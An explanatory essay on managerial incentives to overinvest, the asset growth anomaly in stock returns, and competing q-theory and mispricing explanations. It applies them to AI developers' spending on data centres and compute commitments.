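# Managerial Incentives to Overinvest and What They Mean for Governing AI Labs

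## What overinvestment means and who pays for AI computing power

In corporate finance, a company overinvests when it commits money to projects whose expected payoff at the time does not cover their cost of capital, the return investors require for projects of that risk. Economists have long suspected managers of overinvesting, because managers choose the projects while shareholders bear most of the losses. Stock-market data give this suspicion some support. Companies that expand their assets fastest have, on average, earned lower stock returns afterwards, though economists disagree about why.

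The same question now arises about artificial intelligence. Developers train and run AI models on huge numbers of specialised chips in data centres, which supply computing power, or compute. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) added up the forecasts of Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta and found that they would spend $720 billion to $740 billion on long-lived assets in 2026, mostly on data centres and the equipment inside them. If managers spend such sums for reasons of their own, shareholders lose money. Some people also hope that tighter control over this spending would slow the development of dangerous systems, but that claim needs a separate argument.

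### Net present value

Accountants call spending on long-lived assets capital expenditure, or capex. The money goes out at the start and comes back over years, and a dollar that arrives in five years is worth less than a dollar today, because an investor could have put today's dollar to work elsewhere at similar risk. Net present value (NPV) allows for the delay. For an outlay I, cash receipts C₁, C₂ and so on up to year T, and a cost of capital r,

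NPV = −I + C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)² + … + C_T/(1 + r)^T

A project has a positive NPV if it earns more than its cost of capital and a negative NPV if it earns less, so it can eventually return every dollar invested and still have a negative NPV.

Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and brings in $2.5 billion a year for five years, after running costs. The receipts total $12.5 billion, but whether the data centre is worth building depends on the cost of capital. At 10%, the receipts are worth $9.48 billion today, about $0.5 billion less than the data centre costs. At 6%, they are worth $10.53 billion, about $0.5 billion more than it costs. The break-even rate is just under 8%. Nobody can observe the cost of capital directly, so two competent analysts can agree on every sales forecast and still disagree about whether the company should build.

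The answer also depends heavily on how long the equipment keeps earning. In the example, a sixth year of receipts, discounted at 10%, would add $1.4 billion and turn the loss into a gain of about $0.9 billion. If the chips became obsolete after four years, the loss would be about $2.1 billion. Fitzgerald records that Alphabet told investors in October 2026 that about 65% of its quarterly investment in technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. The rest went on data centres, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years.

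Valuing a real project takes judgement as well as a formula. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, value AI businesses by the same method, and they note that the cash-flow figure for AI infrastructure has to allow for power, cooling, networking and dependence on a few customers. They also warn that an analyst's model may leave out growth options, the chance that today's project opens the way to a better one. In the example, an option worth $0.6 billion would be enough to justify building at 10%. Such options are real but hard to check, which makes them a convenient argument for a manager who wants to build anyway.

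Whether a company is overinvesting depends on the return on its next project, which its average return can hide. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), a study of past spending cycles, places the turning point where the return on the next investment no longer exceeds the cost of financing it. For example, a company with nine data centres that are each worth $0.5 billion more than they cost, and a tenth worth $0.5 billion less, is $4 billion ahead, but would be $4.5 billion ahead without the tenth.

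### Bad decisions and bad outcomes

A failed project was not overinvestment if it was a good bet when the company made it. Suppose the $10 billion data centre has a 70% chance of earning $3.5 billion a year and a 30% chance of earning only $1 billion. The expected receipts are $2.75 billion a year, and at 10% the project has an NPV of about $0.4 billion, so the company should build. It still has a 30% chance of losing about $6.2 billion, in which case the decision will look like a mistake. If the odds were reversed, the NPV would be about minus $3.4 billion and building would be overinvestment, even though the company would have a 30% chance of making about $3.3 billion and the decision would then look right.

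Across many separate projects, good and bad luck tend to cancel out, so poor average results are evidence of poor decisions. Luck is less likely to cancel out across AI data centres than across a few hundred shops in different towns, because the data centres' revenue all depends on demand for AI, and they may well succeed or fail together. Either a crash or a boom would therefore be weak evidence about whether companies had overinvested.

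Whether a project counts as overinvestment depends on whose expectations are used to calculate its NPV. An overconfident manager, who sincerely but excessively believes in the company's own projects, will calculate a positive NPV for almost anything. The sensible standard is what a well-informed, disinterested person would have expected from the evidence the company had at the time. Outsiders rarely see that evidence, which is one reason arguments about overinvestment are so hard to settle.

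### The conflict between managers and shareholders

Suppose the chief executive who decides on the data centre owns 1% of the company. At a 10% cost of capital, building it costs shareholders about $523 million, and the chief executive's share of that loss is about $5 million. If running a bigger company brings more than $5 million in extra pay, prestige or job security, the chief executive gains by building, while the other shareholders lose about $518 million. A chief executive need not be dishonest or stupid to make this choice, because they get the benefits of size and bear only 1% of the loss.

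Economists call this an agency problem, because managers act as shareholders' agents but have interests of their own. Agency problems can also hold spending down, since an executive who fears dismissal after a failure may reject a risky project that shareholders would fund. The economist Michael Jensen argued in 1986 that the pressure to overspend is strongest in companies with a lot of free cash flow. He meant cash beyond what a company's worthwhile projects need, whereas in everyday accounting the term means cash left after a company has paid for its operations and investment. Executives can spend this cash without persuading a lender or a new investor. Shareholders can respond by electing different directors, except where founders hold most of the votes.

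### Too much for whom

So far, "too much" has meant too much for the firm's own shareholders. People who say that companies are spending too much on AI often mean too much for the AI industry as a whole, or too much for society once the risks of accidents and misuse are counted. The same project can be too much by one of these standards but not by another.

The industry yardstick is the combined profit of all the firms. A developer gains by winning customers from a rival, but the industry as a whole does not. PYMNTS's *BIS Warns That AI Debt Could Turn Boom to Bust* describes a July 2026 study by Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. In that study, firms competing for a few dominant positions commit too many resources, which leaves the industry exposed if revenue is lower than expected. Such a spending race can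 happen even with perfectly loyal managers, because each firm's spending is sensible given its rivals' spending, though all would gain if all spent less.

Customers' gains belong in the sum too, once the question is about society. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) sets them against the profit that firms take from one another. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) models developers that buy compute to make their AI more capable. Call B the profit that a firm's extra capability takes from its rivals, and U the benefit to customers that the firm cannot charge for. Where the firms are alike and rivals' plans stay fixed, a firm invests more than a planner would exactly when B is greater than U, and

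B/U = λ × profit margin × rivals' combined market share

where λ reflects how strongly customers respond to price. With λ at 3 and a margin of 60% (figures chosen only for illustration), rivals with 70% of the market give a ratio of 1.26, and the firm spends too much. With rivals at 50% the ratio is 0.9, and the firm spends too little. Competition alone, in other words, does not settle whether society gets too much AI investment.

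The planner in that model adds up profits, customers' gains and the cost of compute, but leaves out harm to anyone else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of experts, treats such harm as an ordinary market failure. Its example is a system that people use to make intimate images of others without consent, where the victims bear the harm and the developer does not. The extreme case is a disaster that harms everyone. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates a developer's reasons to race into its preference for early over late rewards, the part of a shared disaster risk that falls on others, and the contest for the prize. The contest is a problem mainly by the industry yardstick, while the shared risk is a problem mainly by the social one, so a remedy for one may not fix the other.

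An invented example shows how the yardsticks can give different results. A developer spends $10 billion on a data centre that will bring it profits worth $13 billion today, $8 billion of which would otherwise have gone to rivals. Customers get a further $7 billion of benefit that they do not pay for. The added capability also creates a 0.5% chance of an accident or misuse that would cost outsiders $200 billion, an expected harm of $1 billion.

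| Present value, $ billion | Firm's shareholders | AI industry | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the data centre | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Profit from new business | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| Profit taken from rivals | +8 | 0 | 0 |
| Benefit customers do not pay for | 0 | 0 | +7 |
| Expected harm to outsiders | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Total | +3 | −5 | +1 |

The firm's shareholders should want the data centre, the industry would be better off without it, and society gains slightly. If the chance of disaster is 2% instead of 0.5%, the expected harm rises to $4 billion and society loses $2 billion. The shareholders' payoff does not change, so a board that served them faithfully would build in either case.

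Shareholders can also lose money on investments that benefit society. Wang and Chen recall that many internet companies of the late 1990s were worth far less than their stock prices implied, while internet infrastructure, search and online shopping went on to become central to the economy. Investors can therefore be right that companies are overinvesting in AI even if AI is useful and the world would be no better off with fewer data centres.

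### Two kinds of spender

Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon fund AI mostly from other businesses, such as advertising, office software, retail and conventional cloud computing. Microsoft alone generated almost $183 billion in cash from operations in its latest fiscal year, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Companies like these can build a great deal before they need outside money, the situation that worried Jensen.

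The four companies' combined free cash flow fell to about $62 billion in the year to September 2026, from $209 billion a year earlier, Fitzgerald calculates. Their operations still covered their capital expenditure over the year, but in the latest quarter Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more than they brought in. In January, BIS's *Financing the AI boom* (2026) had predicted a shift from operating cash to debt, with a growing role for private credit, which is lending by investment funds rather than banks. Some of the borrowing stays off the companies' balance sheets, which BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* calls "shadow borrowing". Meta, for instance, holds a 20% share in data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas and will pay rent for the buildings once they open.

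OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, have no older business to draw on, so they rely on outside investors and rented capacity. OpenAI was on track to spend $45 billion more than it took in during 2026, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). By contrast, Anthropic's operations and investment produced $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of 2026, according to Mowshowitz's reading of its share prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Yet it had also raised $141 billion from investors and still held $131 billion. In November it went public, offering 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), or about $93.5 billion before fees, though the prospectus allowed existing holders to sell some of the shares.

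A company that already makes money needs so much more because of its compute commitments, which are contracts to buy or rent future computing capacity. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has promised at least $475 billion to cloud providers, much of it payable whether or not it uses the capacity. Many of its customers, by contrast, can cut their usage or leave at short notice. A developer that signs such a contract makes much the same bet as a company that builds the data centre itself, so the NPV calculation applies to signing as well as to building.

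The two groups also finance each other. Chipmakers and large cloud companies take stakes in AI developers, which then commit to buying chips or computing power from them. Quartz (2026) reported that the BIS has called this arrangement circular financing and criticised its poor disclosure. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by strategic business partners. Such deals complicate investment calculations on both sides. For example, when a cloud company works out the NPV of a new data centre, it counts the rent that a developer has promised to pay. If part of that rent is the cloud company's own investment being returned, the contract is weaker evidence of demand than it appears.

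A cloud company that owns a data centre records it as an asset on its balance sheet, while the developer whose commitment to use it justified its construction may record nothing until the capacity becomes available. Measuring expansion by total assets will therefore capture much of the AI build-out at Amazon or Microsoft, but far less of it at the developers that will use the machines.

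## The asset growth anomaly

Total assets are a crude measure of expansion, but listed companies report them every year, so researchers can compare thousands of companies over decades. In *Asset Growth and the Cross‐Section of Stock Returns*, Cooper, Gulen and Schill (2008) compared US companies between 1968 and 2003. They found that the companies whose assets had grown fastest later earned much lower stock returns than those whose assets had grown slowest or shrunk. Economists call this the asset growth anomaly because standard models of risk do not predict it. Overinvestment by managers would produce this pattern if investors were slow to notice it, but economists have proposed other causes too.

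### How researchers produce the result

Researchers imitate an investor who trades once a year. At the end of June they compute each company's asset growth from its last two annual balance sheets:

asset growth = (latest total assets − previous total assets) / previous total assets

A company whose assets went from $2 billion to $2.5 billion has asset growth of 25%. By June, at least six months have passed since the end of the accounting year, so a real investor could have known the figures.

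The researchers then rank the companies, divide them into ten equal groups and record each group's return from July to the following June. They repeat this every year using new balance sheets, which gives a monthly series of returns for each group over several decades. Schill described the method to Darden, the University of Virginia business school where he teaches, as "the absolute easiest trading strategy imaginable", because the investor works one day a year.

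Riskier shares should earn more on average, so a gap between two groups might only reflect a difference in risk. To allow for this, researchers often use a model from the economists Eugene Fama and Kenneth French. For each group they estimate

R − R_f = α + b·MKT + s·SMB + h·HML + e

Here R is the group's return in a month and R_f is the return on safe short-term government debt. MKT is the return on the whole stock market minus R_f. SMB is the return on small companies minus that on large ones, and HML is the return on companies whose shares are cheap relative to their book value minus that on companies whose shares are expensive. The coefficients b, s and h measure how strongly the group's return moves with each of these factors, and e is noise. Alpha (α) is the average return that the factors don't explain. A group with an alpha of −0.5% a month earned, on average, half a percentage point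 less each month than its exposure to the three factors would predict. Alpha will be misleading if the model omits a kind of risk that investors care about, and part of the dispute about the anomaly's cause is over whether it does.

After the adjustment, the slowest-growing group in the 2008 study earned 9.1% in the year after the ranking and the fastest-growing group earned −10.4%, a gap of 19.5 percentage points. *Dissecting the Asset Growth Anomaly* (Fu, 2014) found almost the same numbers for the same years before extending the data to 2013. *The Asset Growth Effect in Stock Returns* (Cooper, Gulen and Schill, 2015) added that the gap can last up to five years.

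### Equal weights and size weights

The 19.5-point spread weights every company in a group equally, regardless of size. When Cooper, Gulen and Schill weighted companies by stock-market value, the spread fell to 8.4 points. Before any adjustment for risk, the size-weighted returns were 18% a year for the slowest growers and 5% for the fastest, according to a passage of the paper quoted in Financial Advisor magazine. Adjusting for the three factors therefore removes about a third of the size-weighted gap.

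The choice of weights can reverse the result. Suppose the fastest-growing group contains one company worth $990 billion, whose shares return 10%, and 99 small companies worth $10 billion in total, whose shares all lose 10%. The group loses 9.8% with equal weights and gains 9.8% with size weights. The equal-weighted figure describes the typical company, and the size-weighted figure describes the typical dollar invested. The size-weighted figure is the better guide to Amazon or Microsoft, because the equal-weighted one mostly reflects much smaller companies. In Fu's data, the median company in the fastest-growing group was worth $197 million in 2013 dollars.

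Fu's results for 1968 to 2013 also show where in the ranking the poor returns lie. The table gives five of the ten groups.

| Group | Median asset growth | Alpha, equal weights (% a month) | Alpha, size weights (% a month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (slowest) | −21.6% | +0.54 | +0.05 |
| 6 | +10.6% | +0.17 | +0.08 |
| 8 | +24.2% | −0.09 | +0.03 |
| 9 | +42.9% | −0.27 | 0.00 |
| 10 (fastest) | +125.5% | −0.89 | −0.46 |

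With equal weights, returns fall steadily as asset growth rises. With size weights, they hardly change until the tenth group, where the median company more than doubled its assets in a year. Very large companies rarely grow that fast. A company with $500 billion of assets would have to add more than $600 billion in a year to match that median, which is most of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan to spend on long-lived assets in 2026. Even a huge building programme that expanded such a company's assets by 25% or 40% would only put it around the eighth or ninth group, where size-weighted returns were about normal.

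The 2008 paper reported that asset growth predicts returns among large companies as well as small ones. *The Use of Asset Growth in Empirical Asset Pricing Models* (Cooper, Gulen and Ion, 2018) found the same in data from 1968 to 2016, testing very small, small and large companies separately. But its "large" category starts at the median company on the New York Stock Exchange, so it includes many companies far smaller than Microsoft.

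### Delisted companies and new financing

Fu argues that the anomaly is a mixture of a data error and an older finding. The data error concerns companies whose shares leave the stock exchange, often because they are failing. In the monthly returns file that most researchers use, more than 90% of the 16,916 stocks that left the exchanges between 1968 and 2013 have no return for their last month. For companies that left because of poor performance, the missing return averaged −38%. Researchers who relied on that file would not have counted this loss, although investors would have taken it.

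Omitting delisting returns inflates the measured returns of shrinking companies most. In the slowest-growing group, 9.6% of companies were delisted for poor performance within a year, compared with 1.7% in the sixth group. When Fu included the missing returns, the slowest group's equal-weighted return fell from 1.79% to 1.45% a month. Its lead over the sixth group fell by more than half, to a size that could easily be due to chance. The slowest group still beat the fastest by 1.36% a month, down from 1.59%, because the fastest growers still did badly. The correction matters little for the question of overinvestment, which depends on the returns of companies that expanded.

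Fu's other objection is that the asset growth anomaly might be the same pattern economists had known about since the 1990s, that companies tend to earn poor stock returns after raising money. Few companies can double their assets in a year out of profits, and most of the tenth group had raised money from outside. Fu estimates that new shares and debt supplied 84% of the group's asset growth. About 87% of its companies had made at least one large issue of shares or debt, compared with 3% to 5% in the seven slowest-growing groups.

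Fu subtracted the part of each company's growth that came from outside financing and tested whether the remainder predicted returns. Before the subtraction, companies whose assets grew ten percentage points more had returns about half a percentage point lower over the next year. Afterwards, the relationship was no longer reliable. When every company counted equally, some poor returns remained among fast growers, mainly because of companies worth less than $50 million.

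One of Fu's two measures of financing is too broad for this purpose. It counts any rise in shareholders' equity, including retained profits, so the subtraction leaves little except growth in unpaid bills and similar liabilities. Fu's other measure, from cash-flow statements, avoids this problem and produced much the same result. An earlier, simpler comparison in Fu (2011), *What is Behind the Asset Growth and Investment Growth Anomalies?*, also supports this result. It separated fast growers that had issued a lot of shares or debt from those that had not, and only the issuers did worse than slower-growing companies.

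Defenders of the anomaly have answered part of this. In the 2018 paper, Cooper and colleagues controlled for share issues, profitability and several other known predictors, one at a time, and asset growth still predicted returns. They did not control for new debt, though, and Fu had already warned that asset growth and share issues overlap so much that a regression containing both may not separate them reliably. Lipson, Mortal and Schill argued in 2011 that the effect is pervasive and that contrary evidence results from how the tests were set up. Fu also found no robust effect between 1952 and 1968, when share issues did not predict returns either, although the data for those years cover mostly larger companies.

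Even if Fu is right, managers may still be overinvesting. A company that sells new shares and spends the proceeds on bad projects has both raised money and expanded, so removing externally financed growth also removes the bad projects. Fu's result is harder to reconcile with Jensen's theory, which predicts the worst spending by companies with plenty of cash of their own. Fu found that fast-growing companies without large outside financing did not disappoint their shareholders.

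### Asset growth and investment

The 2018 paper's main criticism is that growth in total assets is a poor measure of investment. If a company with $100 billion of assets spends $20 billion of its cash on a data centre, it has swapped one asset for another and its asset growth is zero. If it instead borrows $20 billion and leaves the money in the bank, its assets grow by 20%, although it has built nothing. If weak sales leave it with an extra $5 billion of unsold goods bought on credit, its assets grow by 5%. Most research spending counts as a cost in the year it happens and never becomes an asset on the balance sheet.

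Cooper, Gulen and Ion broke asset growth into its parts and found that in most of the ten groups the largest part was current assets other than cash, not plant and equipment. These current assets are mainly inventories and receivables (money that customers owe).

They then asked which part of asset growth predicts returns. Economists now include asset growth in their standard models of stock returns, where they call it investment. One such model, by Hou, Xue and Zhang, left 5 of 35 anomalies unexplained when it used asset growth. It left 15 unexplained with capital expenditure in its place, and 8 with non-cash current assets. According to the abstract of the published version, reproduced by Alpha Architect, the team traced most of the predictive information to inventories and receivables. They suggested that asset growth works so well because it picks up changes in the cost of raising money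 from shareholders. This fits Fu's emphasis on financing better than it fits an explanation based on wasteful building.

Researchers can also rank companies by capital expenditure. In Fu's 2011 data, the stocks of companies that had cut it most returned 0.57 percentage points a month more than those of companies that had raised it most, in equal-weighted portfolios. That is about a third of the 1.62-point gap for asset growth over the same years. Both figures are from before Fu corrected for delisting and outside financing, which Fu found explained the two gaps.

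Both measures also miss compute commitments that have not yet reached the balance sheet. Oracle, for example, reported $248 billion of such lease commitments, mostly for data centres and other AI infrastructure, as Athanassakos notes in *Before investing in high-asset-growth firms, consider the evidence*.

### Earnings management and the fade after 2002

Receivables may predict poor returns because managers can use them to inflate profits, a practice known as earnings management. A manager who persuades a wholesaler to take goods it does not yet need, with a right to cancel, can record the sale at once. Reported profit rises, and so do total assets, because the wholesaler now appears to owe the company money. If the money never arrives, investors learn that the profit was not real and the share price falls. The US Securities and Exchange Commission accused the appliance maker Sunbeam of recording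 sales like these, and said that at least $62 million of its $189 million reported income for 1997 came from accounting fraud.

In *Understanding the Asset Growth Anomaly*, O'Donovan (2021) tells the Sunbeam story and tests the idea on data from 1975 to 2017, including the delisting returns that Fu found missing. The balance-sheet items that managers can most easily adjust predicted returns about twice as strongly as total asset growth. O'Donovan also compared the years before and after July 2002, when the United States passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in response to the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The law made top managers personally certify their companies' accounts and raised the penalties for fraud.

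Before the law, the slowest-growing group beat the fastest by 0.81% a month when stocks were weighted by size. Afterwards it trailed by 0.19%, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. With equal weights, the gap shrank from 1.63% to 0.58% a month, which is still about 7% a year. The 2008 study's data ended in 2003, so they could show almost none of this decline.

It is harder to establish whether the law caused this. Trading conditions for large investors changed at about the same time, and competition among professional traders may have closed the gap. O'Donovan replies that institutions did not trade significantly differently after 2002, and that earnings management itself declined. One sign of earnings management, a suspicious jump in the number of companies that just beat a profit forecast compared with the number that just miss, shrank by 80%. This makes the law a plausible explanation,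 but the whole market changed at once, so O'Donovan cannot show what would have happened without it.

O'Donovan's results also qualify the 2018 criticism. After 2002, the easily adjusted items had almost no power to predict returns once O'Donovan excluded the very smallest companies, but the part of asset growth closest to capital investment still predicted lower returns. Investors who bought companies that were building heavily may therefore still have earned lower returns, by a gap smaller than the original 19.5 points and separate from the accounting tricks that once widened it.

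### Industries and estimates to 2025

The effect also varies by industry. Li (2016), in *Asset Pricing Anomalies*, tested 44 US industries from 1963 to 2011 and found it in only 13, with signs that it is stronger where companies face less competition. Some of the other 31 may have too few companies for a real effect to show up. Even so, the market-wide average is a weak basis for predicting what will happen in one industry.

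The most recent long-run estimate comes from *Surviving the AI Capex Boom* (October 2025) by Kai Wu, founder of the investment firm Sparkline Capital. Wu calculated that from June 1963 to August 2025, stocks in the fifth of companies with the highest asset growth returned 8.4% a year less than those in the fifth with the lowest. Larry Swedroe reported the figure in Morningstar's *Why the AI Spending Spree Could Spell Trouble for Investors*. It matches the 8.4 points in the 2008 study only by coincidence, since Wu used fifths instead of tenths, weighted companies equally, and did not adjust for risk or subtract trading costs.

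Wu has a commercial interest in the result. Swedroe notes that Wu's firm sells two funds based on its findings, and people who expect companies that spend heavily to do badly are more likely to buy the funds. The asset growth calculation is easy to check, though, because Wu took the returns from Kenneth French's public data library.

Swedroe also writes that the asset growth anomaly held in all ten sectors of the market and in several regions of the world, but Wu's tests of sectors and regions used growth in capital expenditure instead. Those tests began at the end of 1995, and the companies that raised their capital expenditure fastest lagged their peers in every sector. Growth in capital expenditure is more relevant to AI data centres than asset growth is, but these figures also come from equal-weighted groups.

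In a study summarised by Athanassakos, the asset manager Verdad found that between June 1997 and June 2025, the companies with the highest capital expenditure increased their operating profits by 5.2% a year over the following three years. However, these companies tended to earn lower profits relative to their assets. Verdad also found that the ratio of profits to assets was a robust predictor of stock returns over periods of one to four years.

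Wu's 8.4% is a 62-year average that includes the decades before 2002, when the gap was much wider, and it mostly reflects companies far smaller than those building AI data centres. O'Donovan's size-weighted result is more relevant to shareholders in the largest companies, and it shows no penalty for fast asset growth from 2002 to 2017.

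## Cost of capital and mispricing as explanations

A company's shares can earn poor returns after it expands even if every project it funded was worthwhile. Economists have two main explanations. According to q-theory, companies expand most when investors are willing to accept low returns, so low returns follow. The rival explanation, mispricing, is that investors pay too much for fast-growing companies and lose money when prices fall back. Neither explanation requires managers to waste money, so the more of the asset growth anomaly they explain, the weaker it is as evidence of overinvestment.

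### Investment when capital is cheap

The letter q stands for the value of an extra unit of capital relative to what it costs to buy. Zhang (2017), in *The Investment CAPM*, works out the theory in a model with only two dates. (CAPM is short for capital asset pricing model, the textbook formula for the return a risky share should earn.)

A company starts with capital K and invests an amount I. At the second date each dollar invested pays X, and the company then closes with nothing left to sell. Expanding fast costs extra, for example because the company has to train staff in a hurry. Zhang sets this adjustment cost at (a/2)(I/K)²K, where a is a constant, so doubling the rate of investment quadruples the cost. If investors require a gross return of R, meaning 1.05 for a required return of 5%, the company chooses I to maximise

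E[X]·I/R − I − (a/2)(I/K)²K

where E[X] is the expected payoff per dollar. One more dollar of investment costs $1 plus a(I/K) in adjustment costs, and it brings in a payoff worth E[X]/R today. The company should keep investing until the two are equal:

1 + a(I/K) = E[X]/R

Suppose a = 1 and the expected payoff is 1.20. If investors require a 5% return, the right-hand side is 1.20/1.05, or about 1.14, so the company invests about 14% of its capital. If they require 10%, the right-hand side is about 1.09 and the company invests about 9%.

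Rearranging the equation gives the prediction about stock returns:

R = E[X] / (1 + a(I/K))

Among companies like these, those investing 14% go on to earn 5% on average, while those investing 9% earn 10%. The same pattern appears in the asset growth data. Here it arises without anyone making a mistake, because managers invested until the last dollar just earned its cost of capital, and shareholders received the return they required.

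The company with the lower stock return has also created more value. With $100 billion of capital, it spends $15.3 billion, including adjustment costs, on a payoff worth $16.3 billion today, for an NPV of about $1 billion. The investment by the company whose investors require 10% has an NPV of about $0.4 billion. Each company's share price reflects its gain when the market learns of the investment, before the researcher starts measuring returns.

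This assumes that the companies expect the same payoff. Suppose another company's investors require a 10% return but its expected payoff is 1.26. It will also invest about 14% of its capital, because 1.26/1.10 is about 1.14, and its shares will earn 10%. Heavy investment indicates a low required return only among companies with similar expected payoffs. Hou, Xue and Zhang therefore include a separate factor for profitability in their model of stock returns.

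Required returns could differ because some companies are less risky than others, and they could also fall as a company builds. Zhang (2024), in *Corporate Asset Pricing*, cites a model by Carlson, Fisher and Giammarino in which a plan to expand is riskier than the finished factory, so a company that carries out its plan becomes safer and its investors accept a lower return.

### How well q-theory fits the data

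Zhang and colleagues measure the effect with an investment factor, the return on companies with low asset growth minus the return on companies with high asset growth, after balancing the groups for size and profitability. It averaged 0.36% a month from 1967 to 2023, or a little over 4% a year. Half of its weight goes to groups of smaller companies, which helps explain how it can stay positive when O'Donovan found no gap in size-weighted returns after 2002.

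The model built on this factor did far better on the 35 anomalies than the older Fama–French three-factor model, which failed to explain 27 of them. This confirms that asset growth and profitability predict returns, but not why they do. A factor built from asset growth would also predict returns if investors regularly overpaid for fast growers.

More direct tests have given mixed results. Liu, Whited and Zhang estimated the theory's equation, and it matched the average returns of groups of stocks sorted by capital investment and by two other characteristics. When they also required it to match how widely returns varied, it made large errors in the averages. Zhang also relies on a study by Cooper and Priestley of private companies, which have no share price for investors to get wrong. Investment and profitability were related to returns in much the same way as among listed companies. But without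 share prices, Cooper and Priestley had to calculate returns from the theory's own formula. Since the formula divides by a number that rises with investment, companies that invest heavily will tend to have low calculated returns whether or not the theory is right.

Cooper, Gulen and Schill rejected risk-based explanations in their 2008 study because standard measures of risk did not account for the gap. Zhang replies that those measures are poor. Lin and Zhang simulated an economy in which a standard risk model holds exactly and all prices are correct, then ran the usual tests on the simulated data. Company characteristics still predicted returns better than measured risk did, because researchers estimate risk from several years of past returns, and a company's true risk changes over that time. A gap can therefore remain after the usual risk adjustment even when prices are correct.

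Kogan, Li and Qiao, in *Asset Growth Effect and Q Theory of Investment*, answer a different objection, that the theory is about investment in fixed assets while much of the anomaly comes from inventories and receivables. A retailer that has opened many shops but has too little stock to fill them will buy stock next year and stop building, whatever its cost of capital. Growth in shops and growth in stock are therefore both misleading guides to its cost of capital, but they err in opposite directions, so adding them together cancels much of the error. In US data from 1968 to 2019, the asset growth effect was strongest where the two kinds of asset had grown at similar rates, and it disappeared where their growth rates differed most.

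Kogan and colleagues count this as support for q-theory but concede that it does not explain why required returns differ. The equation assumes only that managers respond to the return their investors will get. That return may be low because the company is safe, or because enthusiastic investors have bid the shares up too far.

### Extrapolation

Suppose a well-informed observer expects a share to be worth $110 in a year, and 10% is the right return for its risk, so the share is worth $100 today. Investors who have watched the company grow for years expect $121, so they pay $110. If the observer is right, they earn nothing over the year instead of the 10% they expected. The investors in the q-theory example earned the 5% they expected.

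Economists call this habit extrapolation, or projecting past growth too far into the future. It costs investors money because fast growth tends to fade. Companies in the fastest-growing group usually have strong past returns for investors to extrapolate from. Ko and Yang (2017), in *Investor Gambling Preference and the Asset Growth Anomaly*, note that in the 2008 study these companies' shares had returned 3.86% and 3.49% a month in two of the years before the ranking, while the slowest growers' shares had returned −0.64% and 0.04%. But q-theory also predicts that share prices rise before a burst of investment, so this history is weak evidence for either account.

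Evidence about whether investors were surprised is more useful. Cai, Li and Zhang (2019), in *Overreaction to growth opportunities*, point out that Cooper, Gulen and Schill also found that fast growers' shares did unusually badly around later earnings announcements, while slow growers' shares did unusually well. Investors who had knowingly accepted a low return would have no reason, on average, to be disappointed by those announcements. The result doesn't show whether managers were surprised too.

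Cai and colleagues reasoned that if investors extrapolate from the past, they should make bigger errors about young companies, whose futures leave more to the imagination, than about mature ones. Using US data from 1963 to 2011, they separated growing companies from mature ones by accumulated profits, dividends and cash flow. The gap in stock returns between slow and fast asset growers was wider among the growing companies by 20, 18 and 13 percentage points a year respectively. The gap was also larger for companies that had been among the fastest growers for several years running. Repeated years of slow growth had no similar effect, which fits investor excitement better than a general tendency to extrapolate.

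To test whether investors treat some fast growers as lottery tickets, Ko and Yang sorted stocks by their largest one-day gain in the previous month. Among the fifth of stocks with the largest gains, fast growers returned 1.23% a month less than slow growers in size-weighted portfolios. Among the fifth with the smallest gains, the difference was only 0.14%. Weighting by size makes it less likely that tiny companies produced the whole result.

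### Limits to arbitrage

If shares are overpriced, informed traders should be able to profit by selling them, which should push the price down. Economists call this arbitrage. Mispricing can last only if something limits arbitrage.

A trader who thinks a $120 share is worth $100 can sell it short, which means borrowing it, selling it, and planning to buy it back for less. But if the price rises to $160 first, the trader may have to buy it back at a $40 loss, because the lender wants the share back or the trader's own backers have lost patience. Such losses can bankrupt a trader who was right about the share's value.

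*Limits-to-arbitrage, Investment Frictions, and the Investment Effect* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2020) reviews the main obstacles to arbitrage. A share whose price moves a lot for company-specific reasons is hard to hedge with other shares. Traders cannot be confident what a company is worth if its cash flows are erratic or few analysts follow it. Trading also has direct costs, including commissions, the gap between buying and selling prices, and the tendency of large orders to move the price against the trader. Shares may also be hard to borrow.

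Most of these obstacles are greater for small companies, so mispricing could explain why the anomaly is larger among them, but q-theory can explain that too. In the two-period model, a stands for investment frictions, which are whatever makes it costly for a company to change its investment. If a rises from 1 to 2, the company whose investors require 5% invests about 7% of its capital, and the one whose investors require 10% invests about 4.5%. The gap in investment halves while the gap in returns stays at five percentage points, so each extra point of investment goes with about twice as large a drop in returns. Small young companies without a credit rating probably face the greatest frictions, and their shares are also the hardest to arbitrage.

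### Selling overpriced shares

The analysis so far assumes that managers ignore the overpricing. They may instead take advantage of it by selling new shares and investing the proceeds.

Suppose a company has 100 million shares, each worth $10 but trading at $15. It sells 20 million new shares and raises $300 million. If it puts the money into safe government debt, the company is worth $1.3 billion, or $10.83 a share. The original shareholders have gained 83 cents a share at the buyers' expense. If it spends the money on a project worth only $270 million, each share is worth $10.58. The original shareholders still gain, but less than if the company had bought government debt.

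Overpriced shares give managers a good reason to raise money, but not to invest it in bad projects. They might do so anyway because they share investors' optimism, or because they can't sell shares at a high price without an expansion plan to justify it. Zhang quotes Titman, Wei and Xie, who argued in 2004 that managers have an incentive to oversell their prospects when they are investing heavily, partly because they need to raise capital.

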